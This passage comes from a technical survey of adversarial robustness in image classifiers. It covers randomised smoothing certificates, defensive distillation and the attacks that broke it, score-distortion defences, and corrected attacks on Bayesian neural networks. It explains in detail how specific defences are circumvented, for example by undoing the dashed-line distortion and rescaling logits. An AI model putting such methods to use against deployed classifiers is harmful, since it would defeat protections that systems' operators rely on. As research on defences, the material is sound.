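For the fair coin there are two such rules: output 1 if either classifier does, or output 1 only if both do. If the attacked image in the game has label 1, the "either" rule always classifies it correctly, while the coin does so 50% of the time. But on an image with label 0, the attacker has to fool only one classifier. In the four-input example, the "both" rule is better. Neither classifier is vulnerable at the label-1 input, and at most one of the other three inputs has a perturbation that fools both, so the risk is at most 1/6, compared with 1/4 for the coin.

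This does not contradict the advantage of mixing, because the mixture beat every *linear* classifier, and the threshold classifier that beats the mixture need not be linear. For the lines around the circle, the classifier that answers 1 when more than three quarters of the linear classifiers do has a circular boundary of radius 1.41ε. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing a finite number of two-class classifiers gives no advantage if the family already contains the "either" and "both" combinations of its members. Neural networks large enough to run two smaller ones and combine their answers come close to meeting this condition. The theorem does not show how to train the larger network, so randomness may still help if nobody can train it well.

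*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a more practical way to remove the randomness. Its procedure draws the random numbers once, stores them, and classifies every input by majority vote over the stored draws. With enough draws, the adversarial loss of the resulting deterministic classifier is, with high probability, close to that of the randomised one.

With three classes, a random classifier can have a lower adversarial risk than any deterministic one. Suppose three images with different labels lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1.1. The attacker can move any two of the images to a common point, but not all three, since the centre of the triangle is 1.15 from each corner. A deterministic classifier has to give each common point a single label, so at most one image is safe and the risk is at least 2/3. A random classifier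 can choose between the two labels with equal probability at any point that two images can reach. Each image is then classified correctly under attack with probability 1/2, so the risk is 1/2. This cannot happen with two classes, because two corners of the triangle would have the same label. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues credit the first example of a gap with several classes to *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022). Nobody has yet characterised how often such gaps arise in real data.

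An older argument for randomness relies on a weaker attacker. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) penalise the attacker either for each input moved or for the distance moved. The attacker then moves only inputs near the boundary. If inputs of class 1 leave a band along the boundary, the defender's best reply is to relabel the band, which changes the attacker's best move, so they never reach a deterministic equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues conclude that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture does better. They also show that a deterministic equilibrium can exist without the penalty, so their conclusion depends on the penalty. They reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that later work found the training method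 inadequate.

### Randomised smoothing

For a classifier that adds noise to its input, the threshold construction with α = 1/2 gives a well-known defence called randomised smoothing. It starts from any base classifier f and defines a new one, g, by a vote over noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class k with the largest P[f(x + z) = k], where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel

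Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a certificate for the smoothed classifier g, which guarantees that no perturbation within a stated L2 radius changes the label g gives to a particular image. Unlike earlier guarantees for smoothing, theirs is tight, meaning that nobody could certify a larger radius knowing only how often the base classifier f returns each class under the noise.

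Suppose f returns class c on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above 1/2. The attacker shifts the image by a vector of length r, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The base classifier could be anything, so one has to ask which f would lose the most votes for c. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, the worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Only the noise along the shift matters for this f, and it is an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, and after the shift the share of votes for c is

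Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above 1/2, and the label therefore stays c, for any shift shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives a second form of the certificate, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest class probabilities. This equals R when only two classes receive votes.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation with L2 length ε√3072 = 55.4ε. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers changes of up to about 2.9/255 per value, while the usual test budget is 8/255. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the same radius covers only about 0.4/255. Certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74, which means p must be about 0.9997 at the same noise level. More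 noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but f must then classify images that are mostly noise.

This guarantee holds for any function f, even one whose gradient is zero everywhere, and covers every perturbation within the radius, however the attacker finds it, so it does not depend on hiding gradients. Unlike Carbone and colleagues' theorem, the proof also applies off the data manifold, because it limits how fast the votes can change everywhere, with Φ⁻¹(p) falling by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Smoothing gives the attacker a more useful gradient than f had, because averaging over Gaussian noise turns even a hard label into a smoothly varying probability.

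### Sampling error, abstention and cost

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running f on many noisy copies, and certify only what the estimate supports with a chosen confidence. If 900 of 1,000 copies return class c, one can be 99.9% confident that p is above about 0.87. The certified radius at σ = 0.5 is then 0.56 instead of 0.64. Even if every copy returns c, the number of copies limits the radius:

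| Noisy copies, all labelled c | Lower bound on p (99.9% confidence) | Certified L2 radius, σ = 0.5 | Per pixel on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 3.5/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 5.7/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 | 7.4/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 | 8.8/255 |

At this noise level, certifying an image for 8/255 takes about 27,000 runs of the network, all predicting the same class. The chance that the certificate is wrong is at most one in a thousand for each image at this confidence level.

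If the lower bound on p does not exceed 1/2, the procedure has to abstain. With a true p of 0.52, 1,000 copies are usually too few to show that c has a majority, and a typical run needs about 6,000. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that receive both the correct label and a certificate at a stated radius, so an abstention counts as a failure. An attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to make the classifier abstain by pushing an image towards a tie, but not within a radius that the procedure has certified with more votes than it needed.

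The base classifier must also work on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares older methods on CIFAR-10 and reports that one of them had a certified accuracy of 69.8% when its network was trained on noisy images. Without that training, its certified accuracy was 10.2%, about the same as guessing among the ten classes. These certificates use an L1 budget of 0.5, which means the sizes of all the pixel changes can add up to at most 0.5.

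The 2026 method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. It treats the network as linear near the image, calculates how the noise would spread through the linear version, and describes the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities). The reported speed-up is nearly tenfold. Reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 84.3% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, against 69.8% and 29.2% for the best older method in the comparison.

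These figures should be treated with caution because a calculation about a linear version of a network proves something about the real, nonlinear network only if it also bounds the difference between them. The figures drop surprisingly little as the radius grows sixfold, so the certificates are worth checking, for instance by attacking images inside their certified radius, where a single success would refute a certificate. The figures also provide little evidence about robustness under the usual per-pixel budget, since an L1 limit of 3.0 spread evenly over 3,072 values allows a change of only 0.25/255 to each.

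### Surviving random noise is not enough

A classifier that tolerates heavy random noise may still fail against a tiny chosen perturbation. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound for an image with n values that lies at distance ε from a flat boundary. If someone draws a perturbation uniformly from a ball of radius δ, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

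½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, this is about one in ten million. As in the earlier linear example, this is because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, while aimed changes add up.

Sutton and colleagues tested this on networks that each distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. On the median pair, a gradient attack fooled the network on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. When the perturbations were up to twice as long as the smallest successful attack, at least one fooled the network on 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, the attack succeeded on 94% of images, and random perturbations ten times as long caused an error on 2.5% of those.

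The 41% is far above the theorem's limit for a flat boundary, about 0.02% for 2,000 tries. Either real boundaries bend towards the image in many places or the gradient attack missed closer errors. The practical warning still holds, since noise two to five times as long as the attack's perturbation produced almost no errors. Training on noisy images left the networks nearly as vulnerable to attack and made them considerably less accurate.

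Sutton and colleagues conclude that certifying robustness by adding noise is inefficient in high dimensions. This is true when the noise is used to search f for adversarial examples. It doesn't apply to smoothing, which certifies the vote g, while f may remain easy to fool at the same image. Smoothing also needs far more noise than the radius it certifies. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × 55.4 = 27.7, or 43 times the radius of 0.64 that it certified above.

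### Certificates for Bayesian neural networks

For a Bayesian neural network, one might certify the share of networks in the posterior that are safe at an image, meaning that no permitted perturbation makes them mislabel it. One might also certify the label that the posterior predictive mean gives the image.

In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Cardelli, Wicker and co-authors draw networks from the posterior and check each one to estimate the share that are safe. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), compute a lower bound on this share that is not subject to sampling error. They look for boxes in the space of weights within which every network is safe, check each box by passing intervals of possible values through the layers, and add up the posterior probability of the boxes. A later paper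 by the same group, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), bounds both the share and the decision based on the networks' average prediction.

A high share of safe networks does not guarantee that the average is safe. Suppose there are two classes and 60% of the networks are safe, but under attack they give the true class a probability of only 0.51, while the other 40% give it 0. The mean is then 0.31 and the label flips. If 90% of the networks were safe and always gave the true class at least 0.6, the mean would be at least 0.54 and the label would hold.

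A low share of safe classifiers doesn't show that their average is vulnerable either. In the example of the lines around the circle, the attacker can fool each classifier individually, so the share is zero, yet no permitted perturbation changes the majority vote. For a classifier that draws one network from the posterior at each query, the share is a lower bound on robust accuracy, even if the attacker sees the draw. All of these certificates apply to the computed approximate posterior, and they don't require its gradients to cancel.

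### Ambiguous labels and a weaker standard

Some images have no single correct label, which limits the accuracy of every classifier, randomised or not. The lowest possible error rate is called the Bayes error, and a classifier reaches it by always choosing the most probable class. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) reports that more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of CIFAR-10 by many people, could receive uncertain labels. The resulting Bayes error is much smaller than a third. For example, if people split 90 to 10 on a third of the images and agreed on the rest, it would be 3.3%.

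An attacker lowers the highest accuracy a classifier can reach. Suppose inputs are single numbers and two equally common classes are spread evenly, class 0 from 0 to 1 and class 1 from 0.9 to 1.9. A tenth of all inputs fall in the overlap, where any classifier is wrong half the time, so the best accuracy without an attacker is 95%. If an attacker can move each input by up to ε = 0.1, a classifier with its boundary at 0.95 misclassifies every class-0 input above 0.85 and every class-1 input below 1.05, which is 15% of each class. No other rule does better, so the highest possible robust accuracy is 85%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that even when classes don't overlap, perfect robust accuracy requires them to be at least 2ε apart.

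Zhang and Sun study a weaker standard, probabilistic robustness. A correctly labelled input meets this standard if at most a share κ of the perturbations around it change the label. With κ = 10% and perturbations drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, the classifier in the example loses 13% of each class, and the limit rises to 87%. Zhang and Sun prove that the limit never falls as κ grows. They also prove that the best rule is a smoothing vote, which gives each input the most common label in its neighbourhood. Under this rule, every input that meets the weaker standard is also safe from all perturbations in a smaller neighbourhood.

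Supporters of the weaker standard argue that fields such as aviation also accept a small, non-zero probability of failure. They report an accuracy loss of about 5% at κ = 10%, compared with about 35% for training methods that guarantee full robustness. The comparison with aviation suits random faults better than an attacker who looks for failures, and in high dimensions the guaranteed neighbourhood can be tiny. For example, a linear classifier might give weights of equal size to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If an image just meets the standard with κ = 1% for random changes of up to 8/255, an attacker who chooses the direction of every change can flip its label by changing each value by about 0.2/255.

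## Attack experiments on networks with softened outputs

The simplest way to soften a classifier needs neither averaging nor noise. One divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. If probabilities that change gradually near the boundary gave an attacker less gradient to follow, raising the temperature would be a very simple defence.

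Changing the temperature T doesn't move the decision boundary. Suppose there are two classes and the logit of the true class is 3 higher than the other. The true class has a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.54 at T = 20, but the network predicts it both times, because dividing both logits by 20 doesn't change which is larger. An adversarial example at one temperature is therefore adversarial at every other.

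With two classes, the loss gradient is −(1 − p)/T times the gradient of the margin. In the example, this factor is 0.047 in size at T = 1 and 0.023 at T = 20, so the gradient is half as long but points the same way, and FGSM produces the same perturbation. With more classes, the direction can change because a high temperature spreads the gradient over all the wrong classes, while a low one concentrates it on the highest-scoring wrong class. An attacker who has the logits can try several temperatures and keep whichever works best.

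### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) propose a defence that uses the softmax temperature, T. They train a network at a high T and record the class probabilities it outputs for each training image. They then train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same T, and deploy it at T = 1.

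They had two reasons to expect this to work. The recorded probabilities show which classes look alike (a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1), which should keep the second network from overfitting the training images. They also showed that, for fixed logits, the output becomes less sensitive to each pixel as T rises. They reset T to 1 for deployment but expected the lower sensitivity to persist in the weights, though they said this needed further analysis.

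Their test attack uses the gradient to find a few influential pixels and changes each by a large amount, up to 112 pixels in all, until the network outputs a wrong class that the attacker has chosen. They ran it on 100 images from each dataset, with all nine wrong classes as targets:

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
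| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added an FGSM test on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at T = 100.

The first paper's measurements suggest numerical underflow, rather than smoothness, as the explanation. At T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds to zero below about 10⁻⁴⁵.

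The deployed networks were also extremely confident. Papernot and colleagues report an average confidence of 81.06% on CIFAR-10 for T = 20, but that average counts every misclassified image as zero. The network classified 81.39% of images correctly, so its average confidence on those was about 99.6%.

### Why the gradient vanished

Training at temperature T divides the logits by T, so the network learns logits about T times as large as usual. If T is 20 and the margin on some image is 3 after the division, the true class has a probability p of 0.95 during training, and the factor 1 − p in the gradient is 0.047. At deployment the temperature is 1, so the margin is 60 and 1 − p is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 differs from 1 by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer rounds p to 1 and computes 1 − p as exactly 0.

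The wrong class's probability, 9 × 10⁻²⁷, is still large enough for 32-bit arithmetic to store, so some software would still compute a tiny nonzero gradient. At T = 100, the same image has a margin of 300 and the wrong class's probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which also rounds to zero.

An attacker who divides the deployed network's logits by 20 recovers the margin of 3 and the factor of 0.047. Carlini and Wagner (2016) did essentially this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They first checked that distillation had enlarged the logits, whose absolute values summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. They then modified the few-pixel attack by dividing the logits by T and changing how it ranks pixels. Against the distilled network, the modified attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images and changed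 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though the comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

An attacker who knew about the distillation needed only a suitable value of T to exploit it, and could have found one by trial. Papernot and colleagues had argued that such an attacker would have no clear way to exploit the distillation.

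Attacks that use the logits directly can still fail. Even the version of the original few-pixel attack that differentiates the logits failed on distilled networks. It gives equal weight to a change in any logit, even one so low that its class has no chance of being predicted, and distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes.

In a second paper the following month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the loss altogether. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises

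‖δ‖² + c · max(max over k ≠ t of z_k − z_t, −κ)

where δ is the perturbation, c balances its size against success, and κ sets how decisively t must win. A difference of logits contains no factor 1 − p, so it can't saturate. This attack and its L0 and L-infinity versions succeeded on every image, with and without distillation.

Distillation increased the average L2 length of the perturbations needed to reach a randomly chosen target class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which seems too dismissive of an 80% increase on CIFAR-10. But the L-infinity attack on the distilled CIFAR-10 network needed an average L-infinity distance of only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the usual limit of 8/255. Raising the temperature did not increase the required L2 length on MNIST (the correlation was −0.05), although it had made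 the older attack fail more and more often.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" also attacked a distilled network without using its gradient. It generated adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, with a high value of κ, the margin by which the wrong class has to win, and tested them on the distilled one. At κ = 40, nearly all of them fooled it. κ = 20 was enough for examples to transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation may have given a little protection here too.

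FGSM still failed on distilled networks after division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. This failure doesn't show that the defence works, since stronger attacks succeeded every time. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that attacks much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's also get past distillation, including a targeted version of the gradient-sign method. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that distillation can count as gradient masking, and that Papernot and colleagues later revised the method to address its numerical instabilities.

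### Label smoothing

Distillation is poor evidence that softened outputs protect a network from attack, because the distilled networks that resisted attack had saturated outputs. Label smoothing is a better test. It trains the network towards a target such as 0.9 for the correct class, instead of 1, and a small positive number for each wrong class.

Papernot and colleagues tried label smoothing on MNIST, with targets of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The training loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5, so label smoothing discourages the very large margins that distillation creates. At that gap, 1 − p is about 0.09, where p is the probability of the correct class, and the attacker has a usable gradient.

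The few-pixel attack succeeded 86% of the time against this network, compared with under 1% for the distilled one and about 96% for the undefended one. Papernot and colleagues also mention that Warde-Farley and Goodfellow had independently found partial resistance to FGSM. They suggest that label smoothing may stop one-step attacks but not stronger iterative ones. This is weak evidence because the attacks and experiments differ, and the 86% comes from a single network. But it fits the saturation account, since the network with genuinely soft outputs was easy to attack.

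### Random scaling of the returned scores

Several defences from 2026 alter the scores a network returns to users without changing the network. They are aimed at black-box attackers who can see a score for each class. These attackers either estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different images, or try random changes and keep those that reduce the margin, as Square Attack does. Both methods depend on comparing scores from different queries.

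Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by a fresh random number m at each query, which is equivalent to using a random temperature of 1/m. This never changes the predicted label, but a change to the input that lowers the true margin from 2 to 1.9 can appear to raise it if m is larger on the second query.

Square Attack, with a budget of 0.05 per pixel, succeeded on 100% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. With the defence, it succeeded on 60% when m ranged from 0.5 to 10 and on 43% when m ranged up to 1,000.

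Dashtbani and colleagues' adaptive attack uses EOT and averages the scores from several queries before each decision. In a separate run with 2,000 images, averaging ten queries instead of using one raised the success rate from 40% to 55% for the narrow range of m, and from 36% to 43% for the wide one. They accept that an attacker with enough queries could average out the randomness, and they offer no robustness certificate.

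EOT is probably not the strongest attack on random scaling, because an attacker may not need to average. The threat model lets the attacker see the scaled logits, and a ratio of logit differences doesn't depend on m. If the top three logits are 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With m = 7 they become 35, 21 and 7, and the ratio is still 0.5. The ratio falls to zero at the decision boundary, so Square Attack could minimise it instead of the margin. One of the losses in AutoAttack already uses a ratio of this kind.

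### False slopes

Other defences distort the scores without randomness. AAA, which Chen and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the true margin with a wavy function of it, so that an attacker who keeps reducing the returned margin gets stuck in a dip. Dashtbani and colleagues defeat it by reversing the attack's direction whenever it stops making progress. This raised Square Attack's success rate from 46% to 81%, but also raised the number of queries per successful image from 115 to about 2,900. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes essentially the same trick, which reduced AAA's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

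*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that adjusts the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points away from the true one. The defense keeps the predicted label and limits the distortion of the probabilities. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and 1,000 queries per image, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%.

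They then tried two adaptive attacks on the same network. EOT succeeded on 24% of images and direction reversal on 30%, both below the ordinary attack's 33.8%. EOT was a poor choice because repeating a query gains nothing when the defence always returns the same answer. The best available estimate of the success rate is still 33.8%, but a well-designed adaptive attack might do considerably better.

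Their measurements of the angle between the true and inferred gradients also suggest that the defence slows attackers but does not stop them. On ten ImageNet images, the average angles ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. At any angle below 90°, a small step along the inferred gradient still reduces the true margin. By their theorem, an attacker using random search with small steps would misjudge a step with a probability of roughly the angle divided by 180°, or 28% at 50°.

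Fu and colleagues designed the dashed line defence to survive direction reversal. They divide the possible margins into intervals of length τ and each interval into narrow bands. In alternate bands, the returned margin rises or falls as the true margin rises. If b is the start of the interval, a true margin M becomes

b + hτ + (1 − h)(M − b) in a rising band, or b + hτ − h(M − b) in a falling one

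where h is a number between 0 and 1. With τ = 8, h = 0.3 and ten bands, an attack that lowers the true margin from 3.6 to 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2 would see 1.32, 4.36, 1.80 and 3.24. Fu and colleagues report that on ImageNet the defence beats AAA even under the worst adaptive attack they tried.

An attacker who knows τ and h can undo the formula's distortion exactly. In the first interval, returned margins above hτ = 2.4 come from a rising band, and those below it come from a falling band. For example, a returned margin of 4.36 means a true margin of (4.36 − 2.4)/0.7 = 2.8. The other intervals work the same way. The defence therefore depends on keeping τ and h secret, but a proper adaptive test would give both to the attacker.

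### An attacker who has the weights

All four defences are designed to keep the label of every image, so they do not remove adversarial examples. An attacker who has the weights can compute the original logits and run PGD as if the defence did not exist. An attacker who sees only labels is also unaffected, as Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both acknowledge, although label-only attacks typically need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for score-based attacks.

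Square Attack fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image that Dashtbani and colleagues attacked. The network defended with random scaling gives each of those perturbed images the same wrong label, so its robust accuracy on them is zero. However, an attacker who uses only the defended network's scores succeeds about half the time.

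## Attack experiments on Bayesian neural networks and their reruns

According to the cancellation theorem, a gradient attack on a wide, well-trained Bayesian network should have almost no gradient to follow. Carbone and colleagues tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and their results became some of the most cited evidence that Bayesian networks resist attack. Four years later, Feng and colleagues corrected the attack code, and the networks no longer resisted the attacks.

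### The experiment of 2020

Carbone and colleagues drew networks from the posterior in two ways. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a weight setting as the position of a moving particle, simulates its motion, and records positions along the way. Over a long enough run, these positions follow the posterior. Variational inference fits a distribution from a simple family, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, as closely to the posterior as that family allows. It needs much less computation than HMC, but the fit is not guaranteed to be close.

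They attacked 500 test images from each dataset with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, estimating each gradient from 250 posterior draws. PGD took 15 steps. For comparison they ran a random attack, which moved every pixel up or down by exactly 0.1 on the toss of a coin. The accuracies under attack, in per cent, were:

| Network | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
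| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Random signs did more damage than either gradient attack on three of the four networks. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that vanishing gradients make FGSM and PGD ineffective. It may well confirm that, but the networks were also less robust than they appear from the FGSM and PGD columns, because a random pattern of signs is itself a permitted perturbation. On the first network, random signs left 15% of the images mislabelled and FGSM left 4%. So for at least 55 of the 500 images, random signs produced an adversarial example where FGSM failed to.

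An attack that does less damage than random perturbations is not following a useful direction, and this kind of reversal was already a known sign of gradient masking. The clearest case is the last row of the table, where PGD, normally the strongest of the three attacks, was the weakest. Accuracy under PGD was 91.6%, about what the team's best variational network scored on clean Fashion-MNIST images (92%).

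Carbone and colleagues also ran FGSM on more than 1,000 networks and measured how much the attack changed the predicted probabilities. Among ordinary networks, the changes were larger for the more accurate ones. HMC networks showed the opposite trend, but masking could produce the same pattern. If the more accurate HMC networks also had larger logits, more of their gradients would have rounded to zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged where the gradient is zero.

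### What was wrong with the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined every paper they knew of that claimed robustness for Bayesian networks, had public code and had not already been refuted. They found three faults in the code for the 2020 experiment.

The attack averaged the loss gradients of the individual networks instead of differentiating the loss of their average prediction. Averaging the gradients gives most of the influence to networks that already mislabel the image.

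The logits were also so large that many gradients came out as exactly zero, the same saturation that had protected distilled networks. Saturation weakens the attack more when gradients are averaged over draws, because only the draws with nonzero gradients determine the attack's direction. Suppose 245 of 250 networks are so confident that their gradients round to zero. The other five, which are the least confident in the label, then determine the sign of the change to every pixel. The attack may fool those five but not the other 245.

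The third fault is what Feng and colleagues call the double softmax. Standard attack software expects logits and applies the softmax itself. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax, and the software applies another. With ten classes and output probabilities p_1, …, p_10, the loss becomes

L = −log( exp(p_y) / [exp(p_1) + … + exp(p_10)] )

If the network gives the true class y a probability of 1, the loss is −log(e/(e + 9)) = 1.46. If it gives a wrong class a probability of 1, the loss is −log(1/(e + 9)) = 2.46. This loss always stays between those two values, while the correct loss ranges from 0 to infinity.

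A squeezed loss does not by itself make FGSM and PGD fail, since they use only the sign of the gradient. With two classes, the squeezed loss still rises whenever the probability of the true class falls, so the signs stay the same. With ten classes, the signs can change because the second softmax changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. The gradient of the squeezed loss also shrinks when the network is sure of either the right label or a wrong one, whereas the gradient of the correct loss shrinks only when the network is sure of the right label.

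The double softmax can offset some of the damage from averaging the gradients. In the earlier example, one draw gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, and averaging the correct loss gradients weighted the second draw 99 times as heavily as the first. With the double softmax, the weights are 0.86 for the first and 1.14 for the second if the remaining probability is all on one wrong class. This is close to the equal weighting of the proper attack, which suggests that the zero gradients caused most of the harm. Feng and colleagues give results only with all the faults corrected together, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

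### The corrected attack and its budget

To repair the attack, Feng and colleagues differentiated the loss of the average prediction, removed the extra softmax and divided the logits by 100 while computing gradients. The division reduces a margin of 60 to 0.6, which raises 1 − p from about 10⁻²⁶ to 0.35. It also changes how much each network counts in the average, so an image that fools the rescaled average might not fool the real one. They therefore scored the finished images on the original, unscaled network.

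Accuracy on MNIST with HMC fell to 11.6% under FGSM and 2.2% under PGD. With variational inference it was 51.5% under FGSM and 0.07% under PGD. PGD was now much stronger than FGSM, as it normally is.

The two attacks behind the fall from 97% to 2.2% used different settings, however. The original attack had a budget of 0.1 and took 15 steps. Feng and colleagues took 40 steps and state no budget beside these results, but their appendix describes breaking the same models at 0.3. For a linear classifier, tripling the budget moves the logit three times as far, so a larger budget could account for part of the fall.

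Two of the three faults, the averaged gradients and the double softmax, also appear in the code for *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, which Wicker, Laurenti and co-authors published in 2021. In that paper, an HMC network appeared to keep 40% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues' corrected figure at the same budget is around 6%.

They also reran a defence by Zhang, Hua and co-authors (2021), which adds a penalty during training to make a Bayesian network less sensitive to its input. At a budget of 0.16, where its developers had claimed the largest benefit, correcting the attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 44% to 24% under FGSM. Accuracy under PGD was already only 11% with the faulty attack, and the correction lowered it to 4%. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy under the corrected PGD was 0.04%.

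The code for that defence had two further faults. Its PGD attack used a step size of 100,000. Because the projection limits every change to the budget, each step moved every pixel to one edge of its permitted range or the other, so the attack could never make a small correction. The attack also took its gradient from one randomly drawn network, while the defence averaged the predictions of many.

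A rough calculation shows how averaging over draws helps an attacker recover the gradient, although averaging was supposed to cancel it. Suppose that for some pixel the networks' gradients average 1, with a standard deviation of 3 from one network to the next. The gradient from one draw has the right sign 63% of the time. Wrong signs offset right ones, so an attack on many such pixels has only 26% of its full effect. With ten draws the sign is right 85% of the time and the effect rises to 71%, and with 100 draws the attack has almost its full effect.

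Däubener, Frank and colleagues noted in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), from the same year as the original experiment, that attackers had already beaten Bayesian networks by sampling the posterior to approximate the gradient. They saw the amount of computation as a problem mainly for defenders, because an attacker needs one adversarial example while a defender has to test several whole models, and training on attacked images multiplies the computation again.

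### Four inference methods against an ordinary network

Feng and colleagues also trained and attacked their own networks, because a flawed experiment does not prove that its conclusion is false. They used HMC, variational inference over weights, Monte Carlo dropout, and function-space variational inference. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at prediction time and treats each random pattern of dropped units as a draw from the posterior. Function-space variational inference, which they describe as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates, fits the distribution by comparing the functions that networks compute instead of their weights.

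Every attack step averaged the predictions of ten posterior draws, and the final label came from 100. For a four-layer convolutional network, with the usual budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.57 | 32.8 | 6.73 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2 | 0.52 | 18.5 | 5.37 |
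| Variational, weights | 2.6 | 0.64 | 14.0 | 5.50 |
| Variational, functions | 41.9 | 0.60 | 23.9 | 5.45 |
| Ordinary network | 37.2 | 1.10 | 34.7 | 8.02 |

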